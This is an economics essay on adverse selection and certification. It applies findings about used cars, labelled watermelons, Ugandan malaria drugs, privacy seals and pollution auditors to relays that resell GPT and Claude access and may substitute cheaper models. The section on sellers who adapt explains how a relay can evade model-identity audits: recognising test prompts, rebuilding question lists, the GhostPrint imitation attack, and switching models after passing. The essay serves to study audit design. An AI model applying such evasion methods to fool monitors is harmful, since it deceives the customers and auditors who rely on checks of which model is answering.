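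The Corvette has many enthusiasts, so its buyers may be unusually well informed, but the auction page may also help. Lewis (2011), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, argues that sellers on eBay Motors overcome much of the adverse selection problem by volunteering what they know. The photographs and description define a contract to deliver the car shown for the closing price. Lewis found that these disclosures had an important effect on prices, as we would expect if buyers believe them.

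### Cars sold soon after purchase

In the largest recent study, Blundell and colleagues found that the problem was worst in a different part of the market. They linked records of every car in Denmark from 1992 to 2009 to the owners' income and wealth. They defined the lemons penalty as the amount an owner loses because dealers, who cannot see a car's exact quality, pay according to the average quality of the cars people bring them.

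One study estimated that dealers' suspicion of defects lowers the price of a car sold after one year by 12% of its original purchase price, on top of an expected 19% loss from ordinary depreciation. For a car bought for $30,000, that would be about $3,600 for suspicion and $5,700 for depreciation. Few people want to sell a sound car after a year, so dealers have some reason to suspect a defect. The penalty fell to 6% in the second year and declined quickly after that.

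The registers don't record quality, so the researchers inferred the penalty from a model of when households buy, keep and sell their cars. An ordinary selling cost might also make people keep cars longer, so the researchers fitted a second model in which everybody could see quality but selling carried a fixed cost. This model predicted that people who lost income would trade down to a cheaper car much more often than Danish households did, while the model with hidden quality came closer to what households did.

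A penalty that peaks in the first year appears to contradict Bond and Lacko, who found trouble only in old vehicles. Leahy and House (2000), in *An Ss Model with Adverse Selection*, also derived a lemons problem that becomes less important as a car ages. The results differ partly because Blundell and colleagues counted years of ownership, not the age of the car. They assumed that dealers repair each car before reselling it, so hidden knowledge starts to accumulate again with the next owner. Lacko put all cars from one to seven years old in one group, which could easily hide a problem confined to the first year.

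These findings are compatible if it matters both how much sellers know that buyers don't and how many sellers have an innocent reason to sell. An old car may have many faults that only its owner knows about. A one-year-old car has few such faults, but hardly any owners have an innocent reason to sell one.

### Why the market shrinks but does not close

In Akerlof's example, people either own cars or they don't, and nobody has a reason to sell apart from the price. *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* (Hendel and Lizzeri, 1999) added a market for new cars and let people choose between new and used. Those who like new cars enough keep replacing theirs, even if they lose money on the old one, and some of the cars they sell are good. In this model the used market never shuts down, and substantial trade can continue even when buyers know much less than sellers.

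Blundell and colleagues found that households also sell good cars when they need cash. Someone who loses a job may sell a good car because they have no cheaper way to raise the money. Such sales have nothing to do with hidden faults, so they raise the average quality of the cars on offer. In their model, the lemons penalty is therefore smaller when incomes are more uncertain or credit is harder to get.

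A small change to Akerlof's own example shows how much difference this makes. Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value a car at 3/2 of its quality. Suppose that a fifth of owners have to sell whatever the price, while the others sell only if the price *p* is at least what the car is worth to them. The average quality of the cars on sale is then

(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × *p*/2 × *p*/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × *p*/2).

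Buyers will pay 3/2 of this amount, so the price settles at 1. At that price, all the forced sellers and half of the other owners sell, so 60% of all cars are sold. Without the forced sellers, no cars would be sold. Even if only a tenth of owners have to sell, the price is about 0.79 and 46% of cars are sold.

The market still works badly for people with good cars. The cars on sale have an average quality of 0.67, compared with 1.0 for all cars. Someone who has to sell a car of quality 1 gets a price of 1, although a buyer who could see its quality would pay 1.5. The owner of a bad car gains because buyers can't tell it from a good one and pay the same price.

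In another 1999 paper, Hendel and Lizzeri offer a way to recognise hidden quality in market data. As Blundell and colleagues summarise it, a sharp fall in price suggests a lemons penalty if there is little trade, and depreciation if there is plenty. Resold model access has very low prices and heavy traffic, which by this standard looks more like cheap supply than fear of lemons. But the test assumes that sellers can't change the quality of their goods, so it could miss relays that switch to a substitute.

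### What supports the used-car market, and what relays have

Inspection helps most with what a buyer can see, as the price of a clean interior shows. If a hidden fault would matter enough, a private buyer can pay an independent mechanic to check for it. Identity tests are the nearest equivalent for relay customers, but a relay can switch models after the test.

Some car buyers can also complain to a third party. At the auction Genesove studied, an arbitrator could cancel a sale for a serious undeclared fault, such as brakes that did not work, if the buyer complained within an hour. The auction house could exclude a dealer who ignored the ruling. Genesove cites an earlier comparison of two auctions five miles apart in Chicago, in which prices were 3% higher at the one whose arbitrator covered more kinds of fault. Shadow APIs have no real equivalent to arbitration. A relay that sells from its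 own website has no auction house above it, and a customer would have to prove substitution with a statistical test that the operator can dispute.

In the 1979 survey, about a third of the used cars bought from dealers came with a warranty. Lacko found that a warranty raised the price by roughly 10%, but that cars sold with one were no better than cars sold without. Buyers were paying for insurance and could not take the warranty as a sign of a good car. Blundell and colleagues assume that dealers' short warranties remove the lemons problem for people who buy from them, leaving it only where households sell to dealers.

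A warranty from a relay, such as a promise to refund customers if another model answered their requests, would be worth little to them. Lacko notes that a seller has little reason to honour a warranty unless somebody enforces it or the seller's reputation depends on it. Most of the operators that Zhang and colleagues traced were anonymous individuals, and the Shanghai operator whom the police detained could not repay his customers' balances.

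Dealers' reputations helped buyers of old cars more, at least where the dealer also had a franchise to sell new ones. Franchised dealers were larger, with an average of 33 employees according to the 1987 retail census, which Genesove cites. Only a third of dealers that sold only used cars had any employees, and those had fewer than four on average. Reputation also had some effect at the auction. When a seller was absent, bidders learned who it was only after the bidding, and the winner could then withdraw, which is useful only if some sellers are known to be worse than others.

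Relays have one advantage over car dealers in building a reputation, because a developer may send a relay thousands of requests a day and can leave at any time, while a motorist may buy a car only every few years. But relays lose most of that advantage because they are anonymous, short-lived and can easily take new names. They also have nothing like a carmaker's franchise. Hoffer and Pratt write that American carmakers have lent their names to dealers' better used cars since the 1940s, as with Chevrolet's "OK" label. OpenAI and Anthropic will not endorse relays in this way, because they are trying to stop the trade.

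Disclosure seems to work when the buyer can hold the seller to it. A buyer who wins a car on eBay can compare it with the photographs. A relay that lists GPT-5 also makes a promise, but the customer can't check it by looking. The labels on shadow API E's weaker offers are more believable, because a seller gains nothing by falsely describing its goods as distilled or unstable.

Laws requiring disclosure have a poorer record. From 1972 Wisconsin required dealers to tell buyers in writing about significant defects. Hoffer and Pratt found that buyers of used pickups there spent no less on maintenance than buyers in Iowa and Minnesota, which had weaker rules or none. Lacko found no effect on the quality or price of cars that Wisconsin dealers sold. Neither result rules out some benefit. Lacko's sample included only 13 older cars from Wisconsin dealers, and at the time most dealers handed over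 the form with the sales contract, when the buyer had already chosen the car.

The relay market most resembles the used-car market in that some sellers have reasons to sell other than poor quality. A start-up with credits that expire next month is in much the same position as a dealer with too many old cars or a household that needs cash. It will sell genuine access at almost any price, so buyers' suspicions will not drive it out of the market. An employee reselling an employer's unlimited account also has little reason to hold out for a better price.

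These supplies usually reach the customer through an account pool and a relay, which weakens the comparison. When a household has to sell a good car, the dealer who buys it has one good car to resell. A relay that buys $10,000 of expiring credit can answer every request for Claude with Claude, or answer half of them with a cheaper model and make the credit last twice as long.

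## When certification has brought good sellers back

A certificate can make up for buyers' ignorance if somebody other than the seller checks the goods. A mark that sellers award themselves can also work if worse sellers could not profit by copying it. Economists have studied both in field experiments and in markets that changed their rules, and good sellers did not always come back.

### Why good sellers pay to be certified

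In Akerlof's used-car example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, buyers value a car at 3/2 of its quality, and no cars change hands. Suppose an honest inspector offers to certify any car's exact quality for 0.1. If buyers compete for certified cars, the owner of a car of quality *x* receives 3/2 × *x*, pays the inspector and gives up something worth *x*. Selling is worthwhile if

3/2 × *x* − 0.1 ≥ *x*,

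which is true when *x* is at least 0.2. The owners of 90% of the cars therefore certify and sell them. After the inspector's fees, trade produces an average gain of 0.405 per car, compared with 0.5 if buyers could see quality for nothing.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that disclosure can also spread without a rule requiring it. Suppose every seller will sell at any price and can prove quality for free. If they all stay silent, buyers pay 1, the average value, so every seller with better goods gains by proving it. Buyers then expect only 0.5 from the silent sellers, so those above 0.5 disclose too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling, as they do the collapse of Akerlof's market, although here the best sellers disclose first instead of leaving first.

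Real sellers don't always behave this way. From October 2011, food inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, asked restaurant managers at each unannounced inspection whether they wanted a letter grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* reports that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and that the better A restaurants disclosed less often than the weaker ones. It suggests that the best restaurants withheld their grades to show they didn't need them, while weaker As and better Bs posted theirs to stand out. A missing grade evidently wasn't always a bad sign, so other restaurants were under less pressure to disclose.

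### Why a certifier may reveal very little

A profit-seeking certifier has no particular reason to inform buyers fully. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the surplus.

Suppose goods again run from 0 to 2 in quality, but their sellers have no other use for them. If the certifier publishes exact results for a fee *f*, sellers with quality above 2*f* pay it and the rest don't. The certifier's income per seller in the market is *f* × (1 − *f*), which is never more than 0.25. If it instead awards a pass to anything above zero, and buyers assume that goods without a pass are worthless, every seller needs one. Goods with a pass are worth 1 on average, so the certifier can earn almost 1 per seller,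 about four times its previous maximum, while buyers learn practically nothing about quality.

Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Disclosure matters more when sellers choose the quality they produce, because they aren't rewarded for doing better if every seller gets the same pass. Albano and Lizzeri (1997), in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, found that how much a certifier discloses strongly affects the quality producers choose.

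Certifiers can also have a better motive for using coarse grades. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, compulsory for large appliances, gives exact figures. A pass mark may attract middling producers who would never volunteer for an exact score, and buyers may learn more overall if more producers take part.

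### Labels that raised quality

In *Melons as Lemons*, Bai (2024) found that watermelon sellers in Shijiazhuang, China, each sold one pile of melons at one price, even though they served the same neighbourhoods all summer and so seemed well placed to build reputations. Bai measured the sweetness of 300 melons from 30 stalls and found that 27% were sweet, 30% tasted plain and the rest were in between. Most of the variation was among melons at the same stall. When Bai asked sellers and shoppers to pick out the sweeter melons, only the sellers did better than chance. Households said they would pay 28% more for premium melons, but 98% said that no local seller was consistently better than the others.

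In the summer of 2014 Bai ran an experiment with 60 watermelon sellers, each in a different market. All agreed to offer a premium pile and an ordinary pile for two weeks, and they chose the melons and prices themselves. For 20 randomly chosen sellers, surveyors put a sticker on each premium melon every morning. For another 20, they engraved the melons with a laser. The last 20 had no labels. The sticker and the engraving both read "premium watermelon", but stickers cost almost nothing, whereas the laser machine cost about $8,000.

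After the two weeks, the sellers without labels soon went back to a single pile. Most of the others kept two piles for the full eight weeks, with very different results:

| | Sticker | Laser engraving |
|---|---|---|
| Extra that shoppers in an earlier survey would pay | 4.5%, not statistically significant | 23% |
| Quality of the premium pile | Not significantly above the market average | Above the market average |
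| Seller's profit compared with no label | No significant difference | 30% to 40% higher |
| Estimated initial belief that the seller was skilled | 4% | 24% |
| The same belief after one good melon | 9% | 40% |

Some sellers in the sticker group labelled every melon except the visibly bad ones. In the survey before the trial, 78% of shoppers who explained why they would pay more for engraved melons said the engraving was expensive and hard for low-quality sellers to forge.

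The last two rows of the table come from a statistical model that Bai fitted to households' purchase diaries, and they help explain why the stickers failed. In that model, a skilled seller supplies a sweet melon 62.5% of the time and an unskilled one 30% of the time. A shopper who starts out thinking there is a 4% chance that a seller is skilled needs four sweet melons in a row to raise that estimate to 40%. Even a skilled seller supplies four in a row only about 15% of the time, and the typical household bought one melon a week. A seller who invested in quality under a sticker could therefore wait most of a season before many customers noticed.

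Bai's theory also indicates how much a mark must cost. Suppose customers stop trusting a labelled seller for good after one bad melon. Let *s* be the chance that a skilled seller's melon is sweet, *n* the chance for an unskilled seller, and δ the discount factor, as in the relay example. An unskilled seller who buys the mark can expect to gain

(*s* − *n*) ÷ (1 − δ × *n*)

before being found out. With Bai's figures for the two sellers and a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to about 0.45 times the value of a sweet melon, for a seller who sells one melon per period. A cheaper mark would attract cheats. A mark that costs more than a skilled seller can earn from it would attract nobody.

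The experiment did not test this deterrent directly, because sellers got both labels free. The engraving worked because shoppers, who did not know this, thought it was expensive, and because repeat customers gave sellers a reason to provide the quality it promised.

The improvement ended with the experiment. A year later Bai traced 57 of the sellers, and none still offered two grades. Shoppers may have thought the label came from a supplier further up the chain, in which case a stall without it had no reputation to protect. The stalls also couldn't afford the machine. Bai estimates that a seller would need nearly 12 years to recover its cost, but that estimate appears to count an average seller's entire watermelon profit, 4,226 yuan for the season. If the seller put only the extra profit from the label towards the machine, it would take more like 30 to 40 years.

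### A trusted seller of malaria drugs

In Uganda, a competitor selling authentic goods had an effect similar to that of a good label. The charity Living Goods and its partner BRAC recruited a woman in each of 49 randomly chosen villages to sell genuine malaria drugs for 20% to 30% less than the local price. Another 50 villages served for comparison. For *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) sent mystery shoppers to the existing drug stores nearly a year later to buy the same type of drug. Six pills from each of 93 stores were scanned with a laser device that compares a pill's chemical composition with an authentic sample.

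In the comparison villages, 36.8% of the stores that stocked the drug sold at least one pill that failed the test. The arrival of a saleswoman cut the share of stores selling such pills by more than half, lowered the stores' prices by about 16%, and made households about 20% less likely to believe that the nearest store sold fakes.

Customers had no easy way to judge the drugs. When ten surveyors inspected the packaging and pills, their guesses explained only 3% of the variation in quality. Patients learn little more from taking the drug, because many diagnose themselves, and those who do not recover may never have had malaria. The researchers suggest that the saleswoman gave villagers something to compare the stores with. If people with similar fevers recovered after taking her pills but not the store's, the store's pills were probably at fault.

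The experiment does not show whether bad sellers left or improved. Stores in villages with a saleswoman were 7.7 percentage points more likely to have closed or stopped stocking the drug, but the difference was not statistically significant. If all the additional stores that left the market had sold fakes, their leaving would account for about half of the improvement.

Lower prices make it harder to attribute the whole effect to information, since the stores also faced a cheap new competitor. The researchers acknowledge that a profit-seeking entrant might not have had the same effect. Customers would have had less reason to judge other stores' drugs against its own.

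### Better information at auctions and on eBay

At an American wholesale car auction, posting inspection reports online helped sellers of bad cars as well as sellers of good ones. An inspector examined each car's body and interior, noted any odd engine sounds and graded the car from 1 (rough) to 5 (clean). The auction house then randomly chose which reports to post before the sale and withheld the others. For nine of the sale weeks, Tadelis and Zettelmeyer list 2,528 cars with a posted report and 2,374 without one.

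Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism*, found that good and bad news about a car's condition both raised competition and revenue at auction. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Information on Auction Outcomes* (2010), reported the largest gains for the best and worst grades. The gains from bad news are surprising, because a report that a car is in poor condition ought to lower bids.

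The explanation is that dealers specialise. Suppose an auction house sells a clean car and a rough one at the same time in separate lanes. Two dealers with rich customers each value the clean car at $10,000 and the rough one at $2,000. Two dealers with poorer customers each value them at $6,000 and $3,000. If the dealers don't know which car is in which lane, each picks a lane at random. A car sells for the second-highest value among the dealers in its lane, or brings in nothing if there are fewer than two. On average, the clean car earns $5,125 and the rough one $1,625. With a posted report, each pair of dealers goes to the car that suits them, and the prices rise to $10,000 and $3,000.

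The reports did not include a mechanical inspection, so they left out the engine and transmission, where Peterson and Schneider found adverse selection. They also described cars that dealers had already sent to the auction. The experiment therefore shows that information can raise the price of good cars, but not whether dealers responded by bringing more of them.

Better evidence on entry comes from eBay, which made its badge for good sellers harder to earn, so that many sellers lost it. An early version of *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) found that new sellers then entered in greater numbers, especially in product categories where more existing sellers had lost the badge. The new sellers included more very good ones and more very bad ones than before. Some existing sellers improved their service, apparently to keep the badge, and a 2018 draft by Hui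 and colleagues reported that overall quality rose slightly.

A stricter standard for a badge can attract newcomers, even though they start without one. If 100 sellers have quality scores from 1 to 100 and the best 60 have the badge, sellers without it average 20.5. If only the best 20 have it, those without it average 40.5, so buyers have less reason to distrust a newcomer. The average for sellers with the badge also rises, from 70.5 to 90.5, so a very good newcomer has more to gain by earning it. The stricter standard hurts the 40 sellers in the middle, who lose the badge and now look like average sellers without one. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) models how the threshold changes both prices and the distribution of quality.

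### Seals and claims that misled buyers

A badge that is too easy to get can attract the sellers who most need to look respectable. TRUSTe issued seals to websites that met its privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained among complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements, did not show the same problem.

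The study covered more than 500,000 popular websites. Edelman identified untrustworthy sites using SiteAdvisor, a service that tested downloads for spyware and submitted email addresses to see whether spam followed. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman's summary of the findings, put the share of untrustworthy sites among those with the seal at 5.4%. Most sites with the seal were fine, but a visitor who trusted the seal would have done better to ignore it. Sites that people already trusted gained little from a seal, whereas dubious sites gained a lot and apparently qualified without much difficulty.

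TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be correct, but if dubious sites are keener to apply, the sites that pass can still be worse than average. A more reasonable objection would be that TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor looked for spyware and spam. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

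Buyers can be just as credulous about claims that nobody has checked. Jin and Kato (2006), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, bought baseball cards from online auctions. A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which is hard to judge from a web page. The researchers then had professionals grade the cards to measure their true quality. Half of the cards came from sellers who claimed high quality and half from sellers who made modest claims or none.

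Some buyers paid more for cards that came with boastful claims, but the cards were no better. A seller pays nothing to describe a worn card as near perfect, so buyers should have given the description little weight. Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's example, they did not lower their bids to match the average quality, and sellers profited from exaggerating.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades, and for years this was the standard example of successful disclosure. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that an A grade increased a restaurant's revenue, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

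Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that better data and methods did not support attributing the fall in admissions to the grades. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grades, and admissions fell across the region in 1998 as it faded. When they applied the original test to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

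Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but an insignificant one compared with the rest of Southern California. The second comparison is more informative because the neighbouring counties had been through the same outbreak. It gives little support to the 20% figure, but it does not show that the grades had no effect. A few outbreaks account for most admissions, and the improved tests Ho and colleagues ran could have missed a substantial effect.

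Higher inspection scores are not conclusive either, because inspectors may become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income. The Transparency Policy Project cites earlier research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher.

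The researchers changed these incentives for a randomly chosen group of plants in a two-year experiment. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the pollution limit. Duflo and colleagues report that the better audits also led the plants to pollute less.

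The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The plants were also responding to a regulator with legal powers, so an honest audit that only informs customers might have less effect.

### Five conditions for success

No study varied every feature that seems to matter, but the successes and failures suggest five conditions.

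1. The mark must be hard to forge. Chinese shoppers distrusted stickers partly because forgers had copied official labels for "green" and organic food. Even an authentic label fails if any seller can buy it for less than the premium it earns. Bai raises this objection to letting a third party rent out laser engraving at a subsidised price. A certifier could avoid the problem by testing the melons first, provided that nobody could fake its certificate.

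2. The seller must not choose or pay the auditor. Gujarat provides the most direct evidence. The condition applies only where a certificate depends on an auditor's word. The watermelon sellers chose their own premium melons, and their customers did the checking by eating them.

3. Checks must continue for as long as the seller could profit by cheating. In Bai's experiment, half of the sellers in each group could earn 100 yuan a week, about a day's profit, if their premium melons passed two unannounced sweetness tests. The reward raised quality under both labels. After it ended in the sixth week, sellers with engraved melons maintained their quality, while those with stickers seem to have let it slip. Outside checks may be able to stop once customers reward quality themselves, but not before.

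4. Buyers must notice the result and understand it. When the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants produced a further fall of 9%, although it used the same threshold. Understanding mattered in Uganda, where an article from Innovations for Poverty Action reports that drug quality improved less in villages where many people had false beliefs about what causes malaria.

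5. Good sellers must be able to enter or expand. A certificate cannot bring back sellers who lack the money, the supplies or the legal right to trade. No watermelon stall could justify buying an $8,000 machine, but a larger supplier could spread the cost over many more melons. Hebei Shuangxing Seed, the company that invented the engraving technology, later sold laser-branded watermelons in several Chinese cities.

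## Whether audits and certificates would restore genuine model access

An identity test for a relay costs a few cents, so expense doesn't prevent certification. Some sellers already advertise test results, and several websites test relays for customers. Whether such schemes would bring genuine sellers back depends on how many sellers who substitute other models pass the tests, and on what sellers do after passing.

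### Badges and test sites

Zhang and colleagues noticed that several services outside their sample displayed "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. A seller that substitutes another model can display such a badge as easily as an honest seller can, so the badge is about as uninformative as the stickers that Chinese watermelon shoppers ignored.

Test sites at least examine a relay's answers to prompts, which they send using the address and key the customer provides. In a self-description reproduced by the security firm Gridinsoft, the site cctest.ai offers to detect counterfeit Claude models, downgrades and expired keys. Another site, Hvoy, is more useful for looking up a relay quickly. The free program api-relay-audit runs on the customer's own computer, so the key never goes to a third party. In a comparison that also advertises the program, its developers count 13 kinds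 of check, against about five at each of the two sites. One of the program's checks looks for hidden instructions that the customer pays for without seeing, such as 3,200 tokens telling the model to behave as the coding tool Kiro.

Verdicts can be hard to interpret. BazaarLink publishes them model by model, and in July 2026 it reported that one relay's GPT-5.6 Sol matched after ten runs and its Claude Opus 4.8 after three. It sensibly gave no verdict on Claude Fable 5 after a single run. But it called the relay's Grok 4.5 a "family match" and listed the observed family as OpenAI, although xAI makes Grok. The label may describe the format of the answers rather than the model, but a buyer could not know that from the table.

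When a customer starts the test, the relay neither chooses nor pays the auditor. A testing site that sold advertising to relays would lose that independence and be in much the same position as the pollution auditors in Gujarat who took payment from the firms they audited.

Some resellers suggest that customers check the models themselves. APIYI, for example, advises spending $10 on real tasks and comparing the results with those from the official channel. This is good advice, but only customers with an official account can follow it.

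### The four-stage protocol

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, in which a buyer avoids any endpoint that fails a single stage.

1. Send at least 24 LLMmap questions. The endpoint fails if its closest match is a different model, or if its distance from the named model is more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's.
2. Run the distribution test by Gao and colleagues at a significance level fixed in advance.
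3. Run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions. The endpoint fails if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%, or if the standard deviation of its response time exceeds 15% of the average.
4. Check that the operator has disclosed a legal entity and registered the website with the Chinese authorities.

In the researchers' audit, the first stage alone would reject 14 of the 24 endpoints, 11 because they matched the wrong model and three because their distances were too large.

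The third stage might reject even the official service. GPT-5's response times on AIME problems had a standard deviation of 189 seconds at OpenAI's own endpoint. If the 15% limit applies to individual answers, OpenAI would pass only if the average answer took at least 21 minutes. Session averages would vary much less, but the protocol does not specify whether the limit applies to them or to individual answers.

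The fourth stage would reject nearly every seller, because only one of the 17 services identified had a valid corporate registration. Even a faithful relay would fail if an anonymous individual ran it. The protocol protects a cautious researcher, but it would admit too few sellers to revive the market if it were used as a certificate.

The researchers also recommend repeating some of the fingerprint questions daily or every few thousand requests, because a relay can change its supplier after passing. They want authors to publish the endpoint's address, the date of access and the raw answers, so others can check the model's identity later.

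### What a pass does to the price

In the worked example, a genuine answer is worth 1.0 to buyers and costs 0.6 to supply, while a substitute is worth 0.2 and costs 0.05. Suppose 30 of 100 sellers are genuine. Without certificates, buyers pay at most 0.44, so genuine sellers lose money.

Now suppose an auditor tests every seller once and publishes the names of those that pass. With LLMmap's error rates from the controlled trial, 97% of genuine sellers pass and so do 5% of substituters. That is about 29 genuine sellers and 3.5 substituters, so the genuine share among sellers with a pass is

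(0.30 × 0.97) ÷ (0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.89.

| Test | Genuine share among sellers with a pass | Price with a pass | Price without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.44 |
| LLMmap | 89% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Distribution test | 69% | 0.75 | 0.22 |

Either test raises the price for certified sellers above 0.6, so sellers can offer genuine access again. The test doesn't have to be very accurate. If 97% of genuine sellers pass, the certified price covers the cost of genuine access as long as no more than about 42% of substituters also pass.

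A market with fewer genuine sellers needs a more accurate test. LLMmap's error rates would be low enough if at least 5% of sellers were genuine to begin with, whereas the distribution test would need about 16%.

Certificates also make it easier to restart a market that has already collapsed. In the earlier example, every genuine seller left and 55 substituters remained. Without a test, 55 genuine sellers would have to enter together before the price covered their costs. With the distribution test, 11 would be enough, and with LLMmap only three. One well-organised platform might be able to coordinate that many entrants.

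### Sellers who adapt

These figures assume that sellers treat the auditor like any other customer. If about 40% of substituters can recognise the audit and answer it with the genuine model, 42% of all substituters pass LLMmap, and the certified price falls back to 0.6.

A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model can profit by recognising an audit and answering it with the genuine model. Using the genuine model for 24 audit questions adds about 13 times the list price of one request to its costs. Passing raises the price it can charge from 0.21 to as much as 0.91 of the list price, and at the higher price it recovers the extra cost within 19 requests.

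Wu and colleagues explain that keeping the questions secret gives only temporary protection. A relay can block questions from a public list by checking each incoming prompt against it, and it can reconstruct a private list from repeated audits. Fresh questions prevent the relay from storing answers in advance, but it can still recognise the type of question. Some sellers might not need to recognise the questions at all. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites GhostPrint, an attack that trains a weaker model to imitate the named model's answers to fingerprint tests.

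An auditor could make evasion harder by posing as a customer, like the mystery shoppers in Uganda, and mixing the test questions with real tasks.

A seller may also pass an audit with the genuine model and switch models the next day. At the LLMmap price, an honest certified seller earns 0.31 per request, a certified substituter earns 0.86, and a substituter that loses its certificate still earns 0.16. Honesty is more profitable only if the auditor tests each seller in at least about half of all periods. This assumes the earlier discount factor of 0.9, that sellers who fail can't be recertified, and that 3% of honest sellers fail each audit by mistake.

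The distribution test does worse here. It supports a price of only 0.75, at which an honest certified seller earns 0.15 per request. A substituter without a certificate earns 0.17, so losing the certificate is no punishment. At those prices, even an auditor who caught every cheat could not keep these sellers honest. A test may therefore bring genuine sellers back without stopping them from becoming substituters.

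Failing matters even less if a seller can try again under another name. A substituter has a 5% chance of passing LLMmap on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, eleven of them give it a 43% chance of passing at least once, which is enough to bring the price back down to 0.6 if all substituters do the same. With the distribution test, three attempts are enough. Since most relay operators are anonymous, a scheme would have to charge for each attempt or verify the operator's identity.

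Certificates can attract new substituters as well as genuine sellers. When every seller substitutes, each earns 0.15 per request. If genuine sellers return and LLMmap certifies them, a new substituter can expect to earn about 0.20, because it has a small chance of passing the audit, which would be very profitable. Certified sellers can cover the cost of genuine access with up to 19 substituters per genuine seller under LLMmap, but only five under the distribution test.

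Mixing is less damaging than full substitution. Suppose every genuine seller that passes LLMmap later sends 30% of its requests to the substitute. About 62% of certified answers are then genuine, and buyers will pay 0.70. That price is enough for a seller that refuses to mix, so genuine access survives in diluted form. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports a test that detected 30% mixing 85% of the time, on average, while flagging 1.7% of honest endpoints. The test uses requests for random numbers and strings, and can also estimate the share of requests that went to a known substitute. But these results cover only pairs of models already found easy enough to tell apart.

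### Obstacles for GPT-5 and Claude

Buyers who cannot reach the official endpoint depend on someone else to collect the reference answers for testing a relay. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes an auditor that collects these answers in the background and refreshes them periodically, so a customer's request triggers only the test of the relay. These buyers can then check a relay, but they have to trust the auditor, because they cannot verify its reference answers or the relay's answers on their own.

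The developers would be the most credible auditors of relays, but they are trying to close them. Anthropic checks identities and, according to the identity-management company Okta, also built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones. Anthropic said it would remove that system because it had developed other detection methods.

A public certificate could help the developer shut down relays that serve the genuine model. Anthropic could send a distinctive prompt through a certified relay, find it in its own records and ban the account that submitted it. If the relay answered with Qwen instead, the prompt would not appear in those records. Certificates might therefore lead to bans mainly for honest sellers. With LLMmap's error rates, genuine supply is still profitable if the bans raise its cost from 0.6 to 0.9, but not if they raise it much further.

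Faithful relays may therefore prefer to let each customer test them privately. That protects their accounts but makes it hard for new customers to find the relays.

The official model also changes. If OpenAI updates GPT-5 and the auditor still has the old answers, honest relays start to fail the audit. Suppose only 20% of genuine sellers pass an outdated LLMmap test, while the pass rate for substituters stays at 5%. The scheme looks healthy because certified sellers can still charge about 0.71, but the 80% of genuine sellers who fail have to sell uncertified at 0.41, which is less than their costs. A long delay in updating the reference would drive them out. A careful auditor would keep testing the official endpoint alongside the relays and suspend its verdicts whenever the official answers changed.

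### Certifying hosts of open-weight models

These obstacles are much smaller when the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can produce reference answers, the companies that host the model do so lawfully, and the developer wants them to do it well.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, already tests companies that host them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how the first verifier sent a fixed set of prompts to each host and compared the resulting tool calls (requests to run a program) with those from the official service. A small error in a tool call can stop a coding agent.

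The successor, released with Kimi K2.6, covers more kinds of fault. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks. A host must first show that it enforces the correct settings. The other five test text recognition in images, other visual input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and software engineering. Long answers reveal memory and compression faults that shorter tests miss. A complete run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each.

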